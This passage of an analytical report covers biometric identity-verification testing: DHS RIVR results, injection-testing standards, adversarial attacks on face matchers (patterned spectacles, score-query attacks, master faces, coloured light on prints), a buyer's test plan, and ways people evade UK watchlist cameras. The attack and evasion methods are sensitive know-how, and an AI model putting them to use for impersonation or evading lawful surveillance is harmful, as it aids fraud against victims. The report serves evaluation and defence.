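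The 99.99% matching result covers more than 7.8 million impostor attempts. With 1,632 volunteers, these were presumably comparisons between different people's pictures, so they resemble zero-effort attempts. The next round will set each matcher's threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. If the first round did the same, the 99.99% mostly reflects that setting. The matchers differed in other ways. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 met all the minimum thresholds, five met the stricter goals, and some had trouble extracting the face from the identity document.

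The document results, published in early 2026, were much worse. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes a test with smartphone images of genuine and counterfeit documents. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the threshold, and four rejected too many genuine ones. Only one system met both thresholds. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document.

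A weak document check can make the other two checks irrelevant. If a fraudster puts their own photograph on a forged licence, the selfie is live and the faces match. At the median detection rate of 87%, such a forgery has a 13% chance of passing. A fraudster who tried five different forgeries would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through, if the results were independent.

The liveness track also found large differences between systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the track included six active systems, which ask users to do something, and 12 passive ones. Only one passive system, from Paravision, met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of them and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. An active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of real users, just over the 5% limit.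 In the department's previous test, the median miss rate for screens and printouts was 2%, although one system missed 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The later test's median detection rate of 53% is for the most successful artefact, so the two figures do not show that products got worse. The newer figure is closer to what an attacker would achieve after finding the best artefact, but neither test measured resistance to injection.

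On 21 September 2026, DHS announced that it would extend its RIVR testing to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The new track will compare detectors on deepfakes made by different methods and test whether they still work when the method changes. Biometric Update describes the track as testing analysis of the media, so a detector could do well without being able to tell a real camera from a virtual one.

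DHS will ask each vendor in the deepfake track for 1,000 fake images that its own detector catches but others may miss. This should produce a difficult test, but including a vendor's own images could raise its score. If ten vendors contribute equally, a detector that catches 60% of the other vendors' images and all of its own would score 64%. DHS should report each vendor's results without its own images. Applications for this track and the next liveness track open in December, and testing will continue into 2027.

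DHS will hide company names in this round unless the companies choose to reveal them, so buyers may not know which product got which result. DHS plans to publish names by default from the third round. Until then, a buyer can ask a vendor for its alias, and a refusal from a vendor that took part is a reason for caution.

### Testing standards and identity rules

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a method for testing injection attack detection. Biometric Update calls it the only formal specification of its kind now in operation. It does not cover presentation attack tests or evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as the chips that store secret keys. A vendor that relies on signed capture therefore needs separate evidence that attackers cannot extract or misuse its keys.

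The international standard ISO/IEC 25456, planned for 2027, builds on the European specification. The 2025 working draft proposed three levels, which later drafts may change:

| Level | Types of false media | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

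A Basic result would therefore involve no attacks. At the other levels, the laboratory looks for an attack that works at least twice and does not estimate a success rate. This makes sense for injection because software can repeat a successful attack many times.

The laboratory then gives each successful attack points for difficulty. Suppose an expert needs six days to develop an attack, and a moderately skilled person can repeat it in less than a day. The draft gives 3 points for the development time, 5 for the expert, 3 for the time to repeat it and 2 for the second person's skill, or 13 in total. Other requirements, such as confidential knowledge of the product, add more points. An attack with 10 to 19 points is rated Basic, and one with 40 or more is rated High.

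Two rules in the draft limit what a pass shows. The laboratory disregards attacks rated above the level of the evaluation, so a product could pass at the Substantial level even if the laboratory found a High attack that succeeded. The laboratory also does not have to create false media if it cannot inject anything in the time allowed. A product that passes this way is hard to inject data into, but its deepfake detector has not been tested. A buyer should read the full report and ask about both points.

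Biometric Update reports that the European identity-proofing standard ETSI TS 119 461 already requires injection tests and documented evidence. The standard covers checks in person, by live video and without staff. Singal reports an end-2026 deadline for trust service providers. This is before the planned publication of ISO/IEC 25456, so laboratories will probably have to work from the European specification. Their methods are still developing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*, which cites a talk by Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium.

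SP 800-63A-4, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's guideline, sets the US rules. It requires an IAPAR below 0.07 for remote checks, whereas the volume on logging in only recommends that limit. NIST also requires periodic independent tests of matching and attack detection, with published results, and a protected connection for every online transaction. The median liveness system in the DHS test would probably far exceed the IAPAR limit against the most successful artefact. If 47% of those attempts pass the liveness check and 90% of those that pass also match, the IAPAR is 0.42, six times the limit.

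The IAPAR limit does not cover injection, which NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* lists separately among the threats its revision addresses. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* recommends authenticating the sensor, protecting the connection, analysing incoming media and combining active with passive PAD. These measures are guidance, and the document sets no maximum success rate for injected video. An organisation that buys a remote identity service should therefore write its own injection test into the contract, with separate results for the phone app and the browser version, because an attacker will use whichever is weaker.

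## Testing a face matcher against adversarial images and worn patterns

In an adversarial attack on the matcher, the attacker shows the camera something that no person would take for the victim, such as the attacker's own face behind patterned spectacles, and the matcher still gives it a high score against the victim's reference. Such an attack does not depend on the victim's likeness, whereas injecting a video of the victim does. A liveness check may not stop an attacker who wears the spectacles, because the wearer is a living person whose face has depth and who can turn their head when asked.

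### Impersonation as a search

The attacker has to solve an optimisation problem, which is to find a permitted change δ to an image x so that

similarity(f(x + δ), t) ≥ T

Here x is a picture of the attacker, f is the network that turns a picture into an embedding, t is the victim's template and T is the threshold. The permitted changes depend on the attack. An attacker who can alter an image file might change every pixel by an amount too small to see, while one wearing glasses can change only the frames, but to any colour.

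Suppose the attacker's ordinary picture scores 0.05 against the victim's template and the threshold is 0.4. These scores correspond to angles of about 87 and 66 degrees, so the attacker must turn the embedding about 21 degrees towards the victim's. A white-box attacker slightly changes each permitted pixel value in the direction that raises the score, as in the earlier linear example, then recalculates the slopes and repeats.

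Avoiding recognition is generally easier than impersonating someone. If new pictures of the attacker score 0.7 against the attacker's own reference, an angle of about 46 degrees, the angle again has to change by about 21 degrees for the score to fall below the threshold. But a change in almost any direction works, whereas an impersonator has to move towards one particular face. A high success rate for avoiding recognition is therefore weak evidence that impersonation would succeed.

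### From pixels to spectacles

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) that fooling a face matcher is much harder outside a computer. When they could alter any pixel of the face, their white-box attack fooled a network trained on 2,622 celebrities in every attempt, changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 brightness steps. But printing and scanning a pattern altered each pixel by 22.9 steps on average, more than enough to obscure such a small change.

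They therefore put the pattern on spectacle frames, where it could be as bright as necessary. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, which still left nearly 10,000 colour values to adjust. The digital attack changed only the frames and succeeded in about 92% of attempts on the same network.

A pattern that someone wears must also keep working when the wearer moves. Sharif and colleagues searched for a single pattern that worked on many pictures of the attacker, and added two penalties:

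quality of a pattern = average success over many pictures − penalty for abrupt colour changes − penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce

The pictures varied slightly in pose and expression, and the search also shifted and tilted the frames. Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels are a problem because a camera may not capture them accurately. An attacker who expects different distances or lighting can include those in the search, but has to find a pattern that works in all those conditions.

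Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. The table gives the share of pictures in which the network chose the target, and the share in which the target's score also exceeded a threshold:

| People the network knew | Target | Target ranked first | Target ranked first and above the threshold |
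|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | A fellow researcher | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The experiment showed that impersonation with a worn pattern was possible, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers knew everything about the networks, stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. At the chosen threshold, the larger network had a false match rate of 1 in 250, 40 times NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000. When the researchers raised the threshold until they saw no false matches, the network recognised only 41% of genuine pictures. A modern matcher can be far stricter without rejecting so many genuine users, and these results don't show how well the spectacles would work against one.

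### Attacking a model from the outside

Few attackers can get a full copy of a commercial matcher. One alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises the picture against a model they have and hopes it also works on the target. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) defines transferability as an altered example's ability to affect models other than the one used to make it. Attacks can transfer because different networks learn partly similar features. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several models at once, an approach that the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes for worn patches.

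The other alternative is a query attack, which uses the target system's answers. Sharif and colleagues tried one on Face++, a commercial service that returned the three most likely people with a confidence score for each. They trained it on ten people, then used a search program to try different colours on digital spectacles and keep those that improved the target's score. All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so that limit would not have stopped the attack. The researchers never printed these patterns.

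In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) attacked a more recent commercial service, CompareFaces from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The attacker uses the service to compare the target's picture with each of 100 artificial faces. The similarity scores are then used to estimate where the target's embedding lies, much as a place can be found on a map from its distances to known landmarks. Finally, the attacker generates a new face near that point, which can differ from the target in obvious ways, including apparent sex.

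The number of landmarks an attacker needs depends on the threshold. If an embedding contains d numbers and the attacker uses k landmarks, the new face's similarity to the target is typically about √(k/d). To reach the threshold T, the attacker therefore needs about

k = d × T²

For d = 512 and T = 0.34, that is about 60 landmarks. Raising T to 0.5 increases the number to 128 but also raises the FNMR.

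The attacker can choose all 100 queries before seeing any answers, so a monitor that looks for someone gradually refining a picture may miss the attack. To correct for similarities among the landmarks, the attacker must also prepare by getting a score for every pair of them, which takes another 4,950 comparisons if each pair counts once. The attacker needs to do this only once per service and can reuse the scores against any number of victims. In one set of tests, leaving out the correction lowered the success rate at the default threshold from 94% to 69%.

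These are the results for generated male faces, using two collections of target pictures:

| Target pictures | Method | Success at AWS's default threshold of 0.8 | Success at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Transfer, no queries | 48.0% | 7.1% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 100 queries per target | 91.5% | 6.0% |
| FairFace | Transfer, no queries | 0.01% | 0% |
| FairFace | 100 queries per target | 93.9% | 13.7% |

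Transfer alone worked about half the time on one set of faces and almost never on the other, so a transfer rate measured on one set is a poor predictor of the rate on another. Adding queries made the attack succeed much more reliably at the default threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, most attempts failed, but up to 41% succeeded in a further test on celebrity pictures. These thresholds are confidence scores, so an operator still has to measure the false match rate at each one.

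An obvious defence is to return only "match" or "no match", which removes the scores this attack relies on. Some other query attacks would still be possible because they need only the final decision. Kim and colleagues worry that hiding scores could conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. That seems a weak reason to expose them, since an operator can explain a rejection to the person concerned without giving every caller an exact score.

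### Optimised photographs as references

Kim and colleagues' generated faces are digital still images, which a bank's app would not normally accept in place of a live face. The method is more useful to someone who can choose their own reference photograph. The researchers generated profile pictures from their own selfies, uploaded them to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, and took the apps' live face checks. The apps gave them verification badges even though the live person and the profile picture differed in features such as apparent sex. A romance fraudster could use such a badge to make an invented person look real.

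Liveness detection does not protect against this attack, because the person in front of the camera is genuine and only the reference is false. The researchers do not report how many attempts they made on the apps, and they describe the attack on Tinder as partially effective, so the result shows that the fraud is possible but not how often it would work.

An older experiment applied a similar idea to passports. Chick's *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* describes how the security company McAfee tried in 2020 to make a photograph that looked like an accomplice but matched a traveller on a no-fly list. The team trained an image generator on 1,500 pictures each of two colleagues and used a face matcher to select the results. In a live demonstration, the matcher compared people with the generated photograph, correctly rejecting a third person but accepting the "traveller".

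The company had no access to a real passport system. It used an ordinary camera and an open-source version of a 2015 matcher, which was only about 95% accurate in the team's own tests. The account describes demonstrations but gives no success rate, and it concedes that a person would probably have noticed the difference between the two men. Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* notes that many things have to go right for the traveller, who must avoid being recognised anywhere else in the airport. Such a photograph poses much the same problem for a passport office as a morph, and the office can prevent both by taking the picture in person.

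### Coloured light and the liveness check

An attacker who has the victim's photograph only needs to fool the liveness check. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind, AdvColor, which shines coloured light on a printed photograph of the target. A search chooses the colour using only the liveness model's yes-or-no answers, while keeping the image quality high enough for the matcher to recognise the face.

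The system they tested consisted of an open-source liveness model, a quality check and a matcher. In ordinary light, 7% of the prints passed the liveness check. Under the chosen colours and in the best position, 96% did. The researchers also report an "overall attack success rate" of 88%, but they define it as the share that matched among the pictures that had already passed the liveness and quality checks. The share of all pictures that passed the whole system was therefore at most

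0.96 × 0.88 ≈ 84%

and lower still if the quality check rejected any. Position mattered too. With one fixed colour, the share passing the liveness check fell from 95% to 60% when the researchers photographed the print from the side.

Two commercial liveness models were much harder to fool. Cao and colleagues took 500 usable photographs under random colours, and the models accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of them. Commercial systems often require the area around the face to be visible, which reveals the edge of the paper, and one of the two models was sensitive to unusual lighting. The researchers could not make enough queries to choose the best colours, so an attacker who made more might do better. Even with random colours, the weaker model would exceed NIST's IAPAR limit of 7% if nearly all the accepted prints also matched.

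AdvColor is arguably a bigger practical threat than the spectacles. An attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no skill in making patterns, and at an unattended door there is nobody to notice the coloured light. A laboratory that tests printed photographs only under normal lighting could miss this weakness.

### Worn patterns in 2025 and 2026

Recent physical tests have dealt with conditions that Sharif and colleagues avoided, but two of the most relevant concern avoiding recognition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch developed without access to the model's internals. Volunteers wore the patch in physical trials, and it was highly effective at hiding them from the model used to develop it. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports success with a pattern displayed on a phone screen, again to avoid recognition, against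 commercial services and a real camera.

For impersonation, 3D shapes may work better than flat patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes AT3D, a method for designing 3D-printed pieces that an attacker wears on the face. The pieces can defeat both matchers and liveness checks, and they transfer better to unknown models than earlier designs. Another method, ProjAttacker, projects a pattern of light onto the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* also notes that adversarial make-up, which researchers have mostly studied for impersonation, has been difficult to transfer to real conditions. The 3D pieces are worth including in a buyer's tests, though not every criminal could necessarily make one that works on the buyer's system.

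### Can one face match everyone?

A master face is a face, usually artificial, that matches many different people. An attacker could use one to try accounts without knowing anything about their owners. To make one, researchers generate faces with software, count how many people in a collection each face matches, and keep adjusting the best ones. They can then make another face for the people the first one missed.

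Shmelkin and colleagues reported in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) that a single face could match more than 20% of the people in a standard collection. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the tests to six matchers for ordinary pictures and two for 3D scans, where one face matched more than 32% of the people. At a bank with 1,000 customers, a face that matched 20% of them would open about 200 accounts with one try each.

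*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published faces on six newer matchers and three larger collections. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, compared with 17 to 22% in the original work for people not used in the search. Chance alone could explain even the 0.31%, because a person counted as matched if any of their pictures matched. The collections had roughly 3 to 14 pictures per person, so an ordinary stranger's face would also match more than 0.1% of people.

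That is strong evidence that a master face made for one matcher rarely works on another. It doesn't show whether newer matchers have master faces of their own, because Terhörst and colleagues reused the old faces and did not search for new ones. They tried to answer that question by calculating the share of people that one face could match if a matcher separated everybody perfectly. The share fell quickly as embeddings grew longer, from 12.5% with two numbers to 7.5% with three in their illustration. They calculated it for embeddings of up to ten numbers and extrapolated to the hundreds in a real matcher, where it became negligible.

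The weak point is the assumption that a matcher separates different people perfectly. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) that master faces come from crowded regions of the embedding space, where a model gives similar embeddings to different people. The published master faces mostly look very old or very young, which fits that explanation. Modern matchers separate people better, but the large differences in false match rate that NIST measured between groups suggest that they still have crowded regions.

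A master face is therefore unlikely to help an attacker much if they have never seen the matcher, though it might if they have a copy. Researchers are still investigating this, most recently in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026). Including a few master faces in a test takes little effort. Nguyen and colleagues' master faces generally still matched in simulated presentation attacks, but an attacker showing one to a camera on a print or screen would also have to pass the liveness check.

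### Judging a claimed success rate

The headline figure from an experiment can shrink dramatically when one condition changes. The studies above include several such comparisons:

| What changed | More favourable to the attacker | Less favourable to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (Kim and colleagues, FairFace) | 93.9% at 0.8 | 13.7% at 0.99 |
| Matcher (master faces) | 17–22% on the matcher used in the search | At most 0.31% on newer matchers |
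| Digital or worn (Sharif and colleagues, ten-person network) | 100% digital | 16–88% worn |
| Liveness model (Cao and colleagues) | 96% on an open-source model, with chosen colours | 3.2% and 10.6% on commercial models, with random colours |

The last row changes two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from better products. The number of people tested also matters. Sharif and colleagues took dozens of pictures of each wearer but tested only six combinations of wearer and target. The attack beat the threshold at least some of the time in four of them. Even if the six were independent, the true share of vulnerable combinations could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

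A claim deserves most weight if the researchers attacked a current commercial product at its operational threshold, with the liveness check on and with patterns that dozens of people physically wore. None of the experiments described in detail here meets all of those conditions. Vendors cannot fairly dismiss the attacks for that reason, however, because they have the access and money to run such a test and researchers usually do not.

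### Have criminals used these attacks?

None of these studies documents a confirmed crime in which someone impersonated another person using a worn adversarial pattern, an optimised face or a master face. The confirmed frauds described earlier relied on blended photographs, animated pictures and deepfakes of the victims. A criminal who has a good picture of the victim does not need to fool the matcher. The known cases therefore give little support to Kilany and Mahfouz's claim that adversarial attacks are the most dangerous kind because they target the neural networks that the latest systems depend on.

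Such crimes may still have happened, because a successful impersonation looks like an ordinary match in the system's records, and an investigator might have no reason to examine the suspect's glasses. Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people in the industry, and half said customers had reported problems with attacks that a person could see. That category is broad and the respondents were anonymous, so the survey cannot confirm a crime, but it is a reason to test for simple attacks first.

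### A test plan for a buyer

The buyer and the vendor should first agree on the software version, the threshold and the number of tries the live system allows. The laboratory then checks that the threshold gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or lower, and tests with the buyer's own camera and the liveness check on.

The unit of the test is a pair of one tester and one target, with a pattern made for that combination. The tester gets as many tries as a real user would, and if the system accepts any of them, the pair counts as one successful attack. This avoids treating fifty pictures of the same spectacles as fifty independent results.

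Every tester should also try the matcher with a bare face and with plain spectacles of the same shape. If either attempt matches the target, the tester resembles the target or the matcher reacts to spectacles in general. Sharif and colleagues suspected that one of their networks had learned to associate glasses with the only spectacle wearer in its training pictures.

A reasonable limit is a success rate of 7%, the figure NIST uses for artefacts. It is stricter here because it covers all of a tester's tries together. A laboratory that sees no successes in 42 independent pairs can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%. But a good product with a true rate of 1% would fail that test about a third of the time, because a single unlucky success is enough. With 88 pairs and up to two successes allowed, the confidence is the same, and the good product passes about 94% of the time. The larger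 test is therefore fairer:

| Attacker's knowledge | What the laboratory may use | Tries | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, no answers | Public face models, published methods and master faces | The live limit, for each of 88 pairs | At most 2 pairs succeed | 3 or more succeed |
| Black-box, with answers | The above, plus 15,000 comparisons through any route open to customers or partners | The same | At most 2 pairs succeed, and monitoring raises an alert during the comparisons | 3 or more succeed, or there is no alert |
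| White-box | A copy of the matcher and liveness model, supplied in confidence | The same | At most 2 pairs succeed | 3 or more succeed |

Kim and colleagues' method would need 13,750 comparisons, 4,950 for preparation and 8,800 for attacks on 88 different targets, so 15,000 is enough. The laboratory can screen patterns digitally and print only the most promising. It doesn't need 88 different testers, but if 22 people attempt four targets each, their results may be related and the 95% confidence no longer strictly holds. The report should then list the results by tester.

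Two shorter tests cover the attacks that need no worn pattern. If customers can upload their own reference photographs, the laboratory should submit optimised photographs for 88 testers, who then take the normal live check. The same limit of two successes applies. To test the liveness check, the laboratory should repeat the test with printed photographs under coloured light and unusually bright light, and apply FIDO's limit of 10 successes in 150 attempts to each kind of lighting.

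The laboratory should also repeat the worn-pattern tests with the liveness check turned off. If the matcher then accepts many more pairs, the system depends almost entirely on that check, which an attacker would bypass by injecting a doctored picture into the camera's feed.

A failure in either black-box test should rule out unattended use until the vendor fixes the problem and the laboratory repeats the test. A white-box failure is just as serious for a phone app that stores the matcher on the device, because a skilled attacker can extract it. If the matcher runs on a well-protected server, the buyer could still accept it after a white-box failure for use at a staffed desk, where an officer can ask the traveller to take off the spectacles.

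## Running watchlist cameras when people try to avoid recognition

Evading recognition by a watchlist camera is easier than impersonating someone, because almost any large enough change to the embedding will work and nobody expects the evader to match. A long watchlist makes evasion easier still, because an operator who compares every face with thousands of references needs a strict threshold to limit false alerts. In the earlier example, the evader had to turn the embedding about 21 degrees to fall below a threshold of 0.4. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.5, about 14 degrees is enough.

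### Hiding the body, the face or the identity

Some surveillance systems run a person detector, which finds human bodies in the video, before the face detector and the matcher. An evader needs to defeat only one of the components the system relies on. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), from the UK Home Office, describes software that detects faces directly, so hiding from a person detector would not help against it.

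*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes the best-known attack on a person detector. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a colourful square picture for someone to hold in front of their body. When they added it to photographs digitally, the detector YOLOv2 found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. They also filmed a printed copy working but gave no success rate. YOLOv2 is a 2016 design, so the result is a poor guide to current detectors.

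Avoiding the face detector takes less preparation. According to Immigration Enforcement's policy, live systems typically need 50 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. If the eyes are 6.3 cm apart and the system needs 60 pixels, a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers only about two metres, or three to four people side by side. Anyone outside that strip, or behind a taller person, may escape the search. The policy also lists head coverings, eating, smoking and looking down among the factors that affect recognition, and an evader can use any of these deliberately.

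Covering part of the face also makes matching less reliable. In 2020, NIST added digital masks to photographs and found that the failure rate of the best algorithms rose from about 0.3% to about 5%, while many otherwise accurate ones failed 20 to 50% of the time. Those algorithms predated the pandemic, and developers have since trained newer ones on masked faces.

### Face paint against ten matchers

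*Adversarial Camouflage* tested whether a painted pattern can do the same job with the face uncovered. A search program adjusted the colour, width and angle of stripes and chevrons until they lowered the similarity between pictures of the same person. Three painters then copied the patterns onto 20 volunteers, taking 5 to 10 minutes each time. The researchers took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances, and tested ten matchers. The table gives the average and five of the individual results:

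| Matcher | Recognised without paint | With a random pattern | With the most effective pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50, trained on Glint360K | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

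The same pattern had looked far more effective in simulation, where an image generator added it to photographs and average recognition fell to 26.2%. With real paint, the result depended mostly on the matcher. About half the comparisons failed on the FaceNet models, an older design, but fewer than one in ten failed on the three transformers, a newer type of network.

These figures probably understate how well the paint could hide someone from a watchlist camera. The researchers took all of a volunteer's photographs on the same day in even light. They also compared pairs of pictures instead of searching a list, which would need a stricter threshold. Several volunteers said that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore a pattern, though nobody measured how often this happened.

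However, painted chevrons would attract the attention of any officer near the camera. *Adversarial Camouflage* itself notes that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity. The printed patch and the phone-screen pattern from the previous section also have to work better than covering the face, so a laboratory that tests them should include a plain patch of equal size for comparison. An operator with a small budget should start by testing scarves, caps and lowered heads.

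### Cloaking photographs before posting them

Image-cloaking tools are meant to spoil the reference photograph instead. The best known is Fawkes (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). Before posting a photograph, the user runs it through Fawkes, which makes small pixel changes that move the embedding towards somebody else's. If a company later collects the cloaked photographs for a face search engine, its model learns the wrong position for that person, and an ordinary picture taken in the street should not match. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%.

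Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this protection cannot last. The user has to choose the pixel changes before posting the photograph, but the company can keep the file and process it years later with a model that the changes do not affect. It can also run the public cloaking tool on its own pictures and train a model to identify faces despite the changes. In their experiments, both methods worked against Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey.

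The argument is persuasive because the company needs only one later model to succeed, and the user cannot take back a photograph that the company has copied. Cloaking might still hinder a careless collector for a while, but it offers no protection against a watchlist made from custody or passport photographs, which the person never had a chance to alter.

### Why the operator cannot see the misses

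Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera in a day, 5 of them are on the watchlist, and the false alert rate is 1 in 10,000. If the system recognises 80% of listed people, the operator can expect

true alerts: 5 × 0.80 = 4

false alerts: 99,995 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10

If evasion halves the recognition rate to 40%, true alerts fall from 4 to 2 and false alerts stay at 10. The total falls from 14 to 12, which is less than the typical day-to-day variation of about three in false alerts alone.

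Officers who check people's identities can separate true alerts from false ones, but they don't know how many listed people walked past, so they can't work out what share the cameras recognised. Two true alerts could come from five listed people passing cameras that recognise 40% of them, or from two or three passing cameras that recognise 80%. If true alerts vary randomly around an average of four a day, about 24% of days will bring two or fewer even if nobody evades recognition. A lasting fall would be noticeable, but it could mean that listed people had started to stay away rather than evade recognition.

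Alert counts do not show how many people on a watchlist the cameras missed. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a campaign group that opposes the technology, cites figures of more than 330,000 faces scanned, no correct alerts and one false alert in the British Transport Police trial. Perhaps nobody on the list used those stations, or perhaps the cameras missed everyone who did. Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers London, also has no column for people the system missed. For example, it lists 12 true alerts among an estimated 18,285 faces in Ilford on 6 January, but not how many people on the watchlist passed undetected.

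### The official error figures

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that people primarily judge the accuracy of face recognition by its false positives. By that measure, the British systems do well:

| Figure | False alert rate | False alerts per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration Enforcement's limit | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test, 10,000 images on the list | 1 in 6,000 | about 17 |
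| NPL test, 1,000 images on the list | 1 in 60,000 | about 2 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | 12 in over 3 million | under 0.4 |

The last row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, which also reports that none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest. False alerts may have affected some ethnic groups more than others, though. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the force's annual report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

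All these rates are per person passing the camera, so they are not comparable with a false match rate, which is per comparison. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a system with 6,535 people on its list would raise a false alert for almost everyone who passed.

NPL, the UK's national measurement institute, also measured recognition by having volunteers mingle with the crowds at five police deployments in 2022. The system recognised them 89% of the time at a threshold of 0.60. Immigration Enforcement quotes this result but runs its own cameras at 0.64, where NPL saw no false alerts. Raising the threshold cannot increase the recognition rate, so 89% is the most that the agency can assume from this test.

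In tests of the software used by Essex Police, NPL again found a recognition rate of 89%, while University of Cambridge researchers found just over half, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. In the Cambridge test, 188 actors walked past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that both tests found the software better at recognising black men than other groups, but only Cambridge found the difference statistically significant.

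The system misses about one listed person in nine if the higher figure is right, and nearly one in two if the lower one is. The actors were there to measure ordinary performance, so neither figure shows how many people the system would miss if they were trying to avoid recognition.

### The UK's 2026 rules for immigration enforcement

The Home Office first tried live face recognition for immigration enforcement at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), the official record, lists 10,264 faces seen, two correct alerts and no false ones in sessions up to February 2026. These figures suggest the false alert rate is probably below about 1 in 3,400, well within the agency's limit. Two sessions on 25 February each list an intervention and an arrest or other outcome but no alert, without explanation. If those two people were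 on the watchlist, the cameras missed as many listed people as they found.

The February 2026 policy allowed cameras only at specified ports, to look for people subject to deportation orders or sought over immigration-related crimes. Legit.ng's *UK Names 3 Categories of Foreigners That Will Face Tougher Visa Rules* (2026) reports that version 2.3, published in October, adds people who have breached the conditions of their stay, if officers cannot reasonably find them by less intrusive means. Eastern Eye's *UK immigration crackdown* reports that this could include people who have overstayed a visa, which can be a civil matter, and that cameras could be used at transport hubs and public events. The guidance excludes under-18s from watchlists.

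The UK's new rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement cover subjects including watchlist safeguards, police cooperation and accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). A person must review each alert and carry out a secondary identity check before anyone acts on it, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*.

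The February policy limits false alerts to 0.1% of people passing and warns staff against concentrating too much on raising recognition. The warning is sensible, since a very low match threshold would produce more alerts than officers could handle. But the policy sets no minimum recognition rate, so an agency could meet the limit with cameras that recognise nobody. The agency should also set a minimum and report the recognition rate separately for volunteers who try to avoid the cameras.

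Oversight is less settled. UA.News' *Britain prepares to use facial recognition for immigration control* reports that William Webster, the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, said nobody had consulted him and immigration use was outside his remit. On 4 November 2026, the government proposed a law and an independent regulator for police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that law enforcement bodies would need evidence from independent bias tests, but mentions no tests with people in disguise.

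### Avoiding cameras to protect privacy

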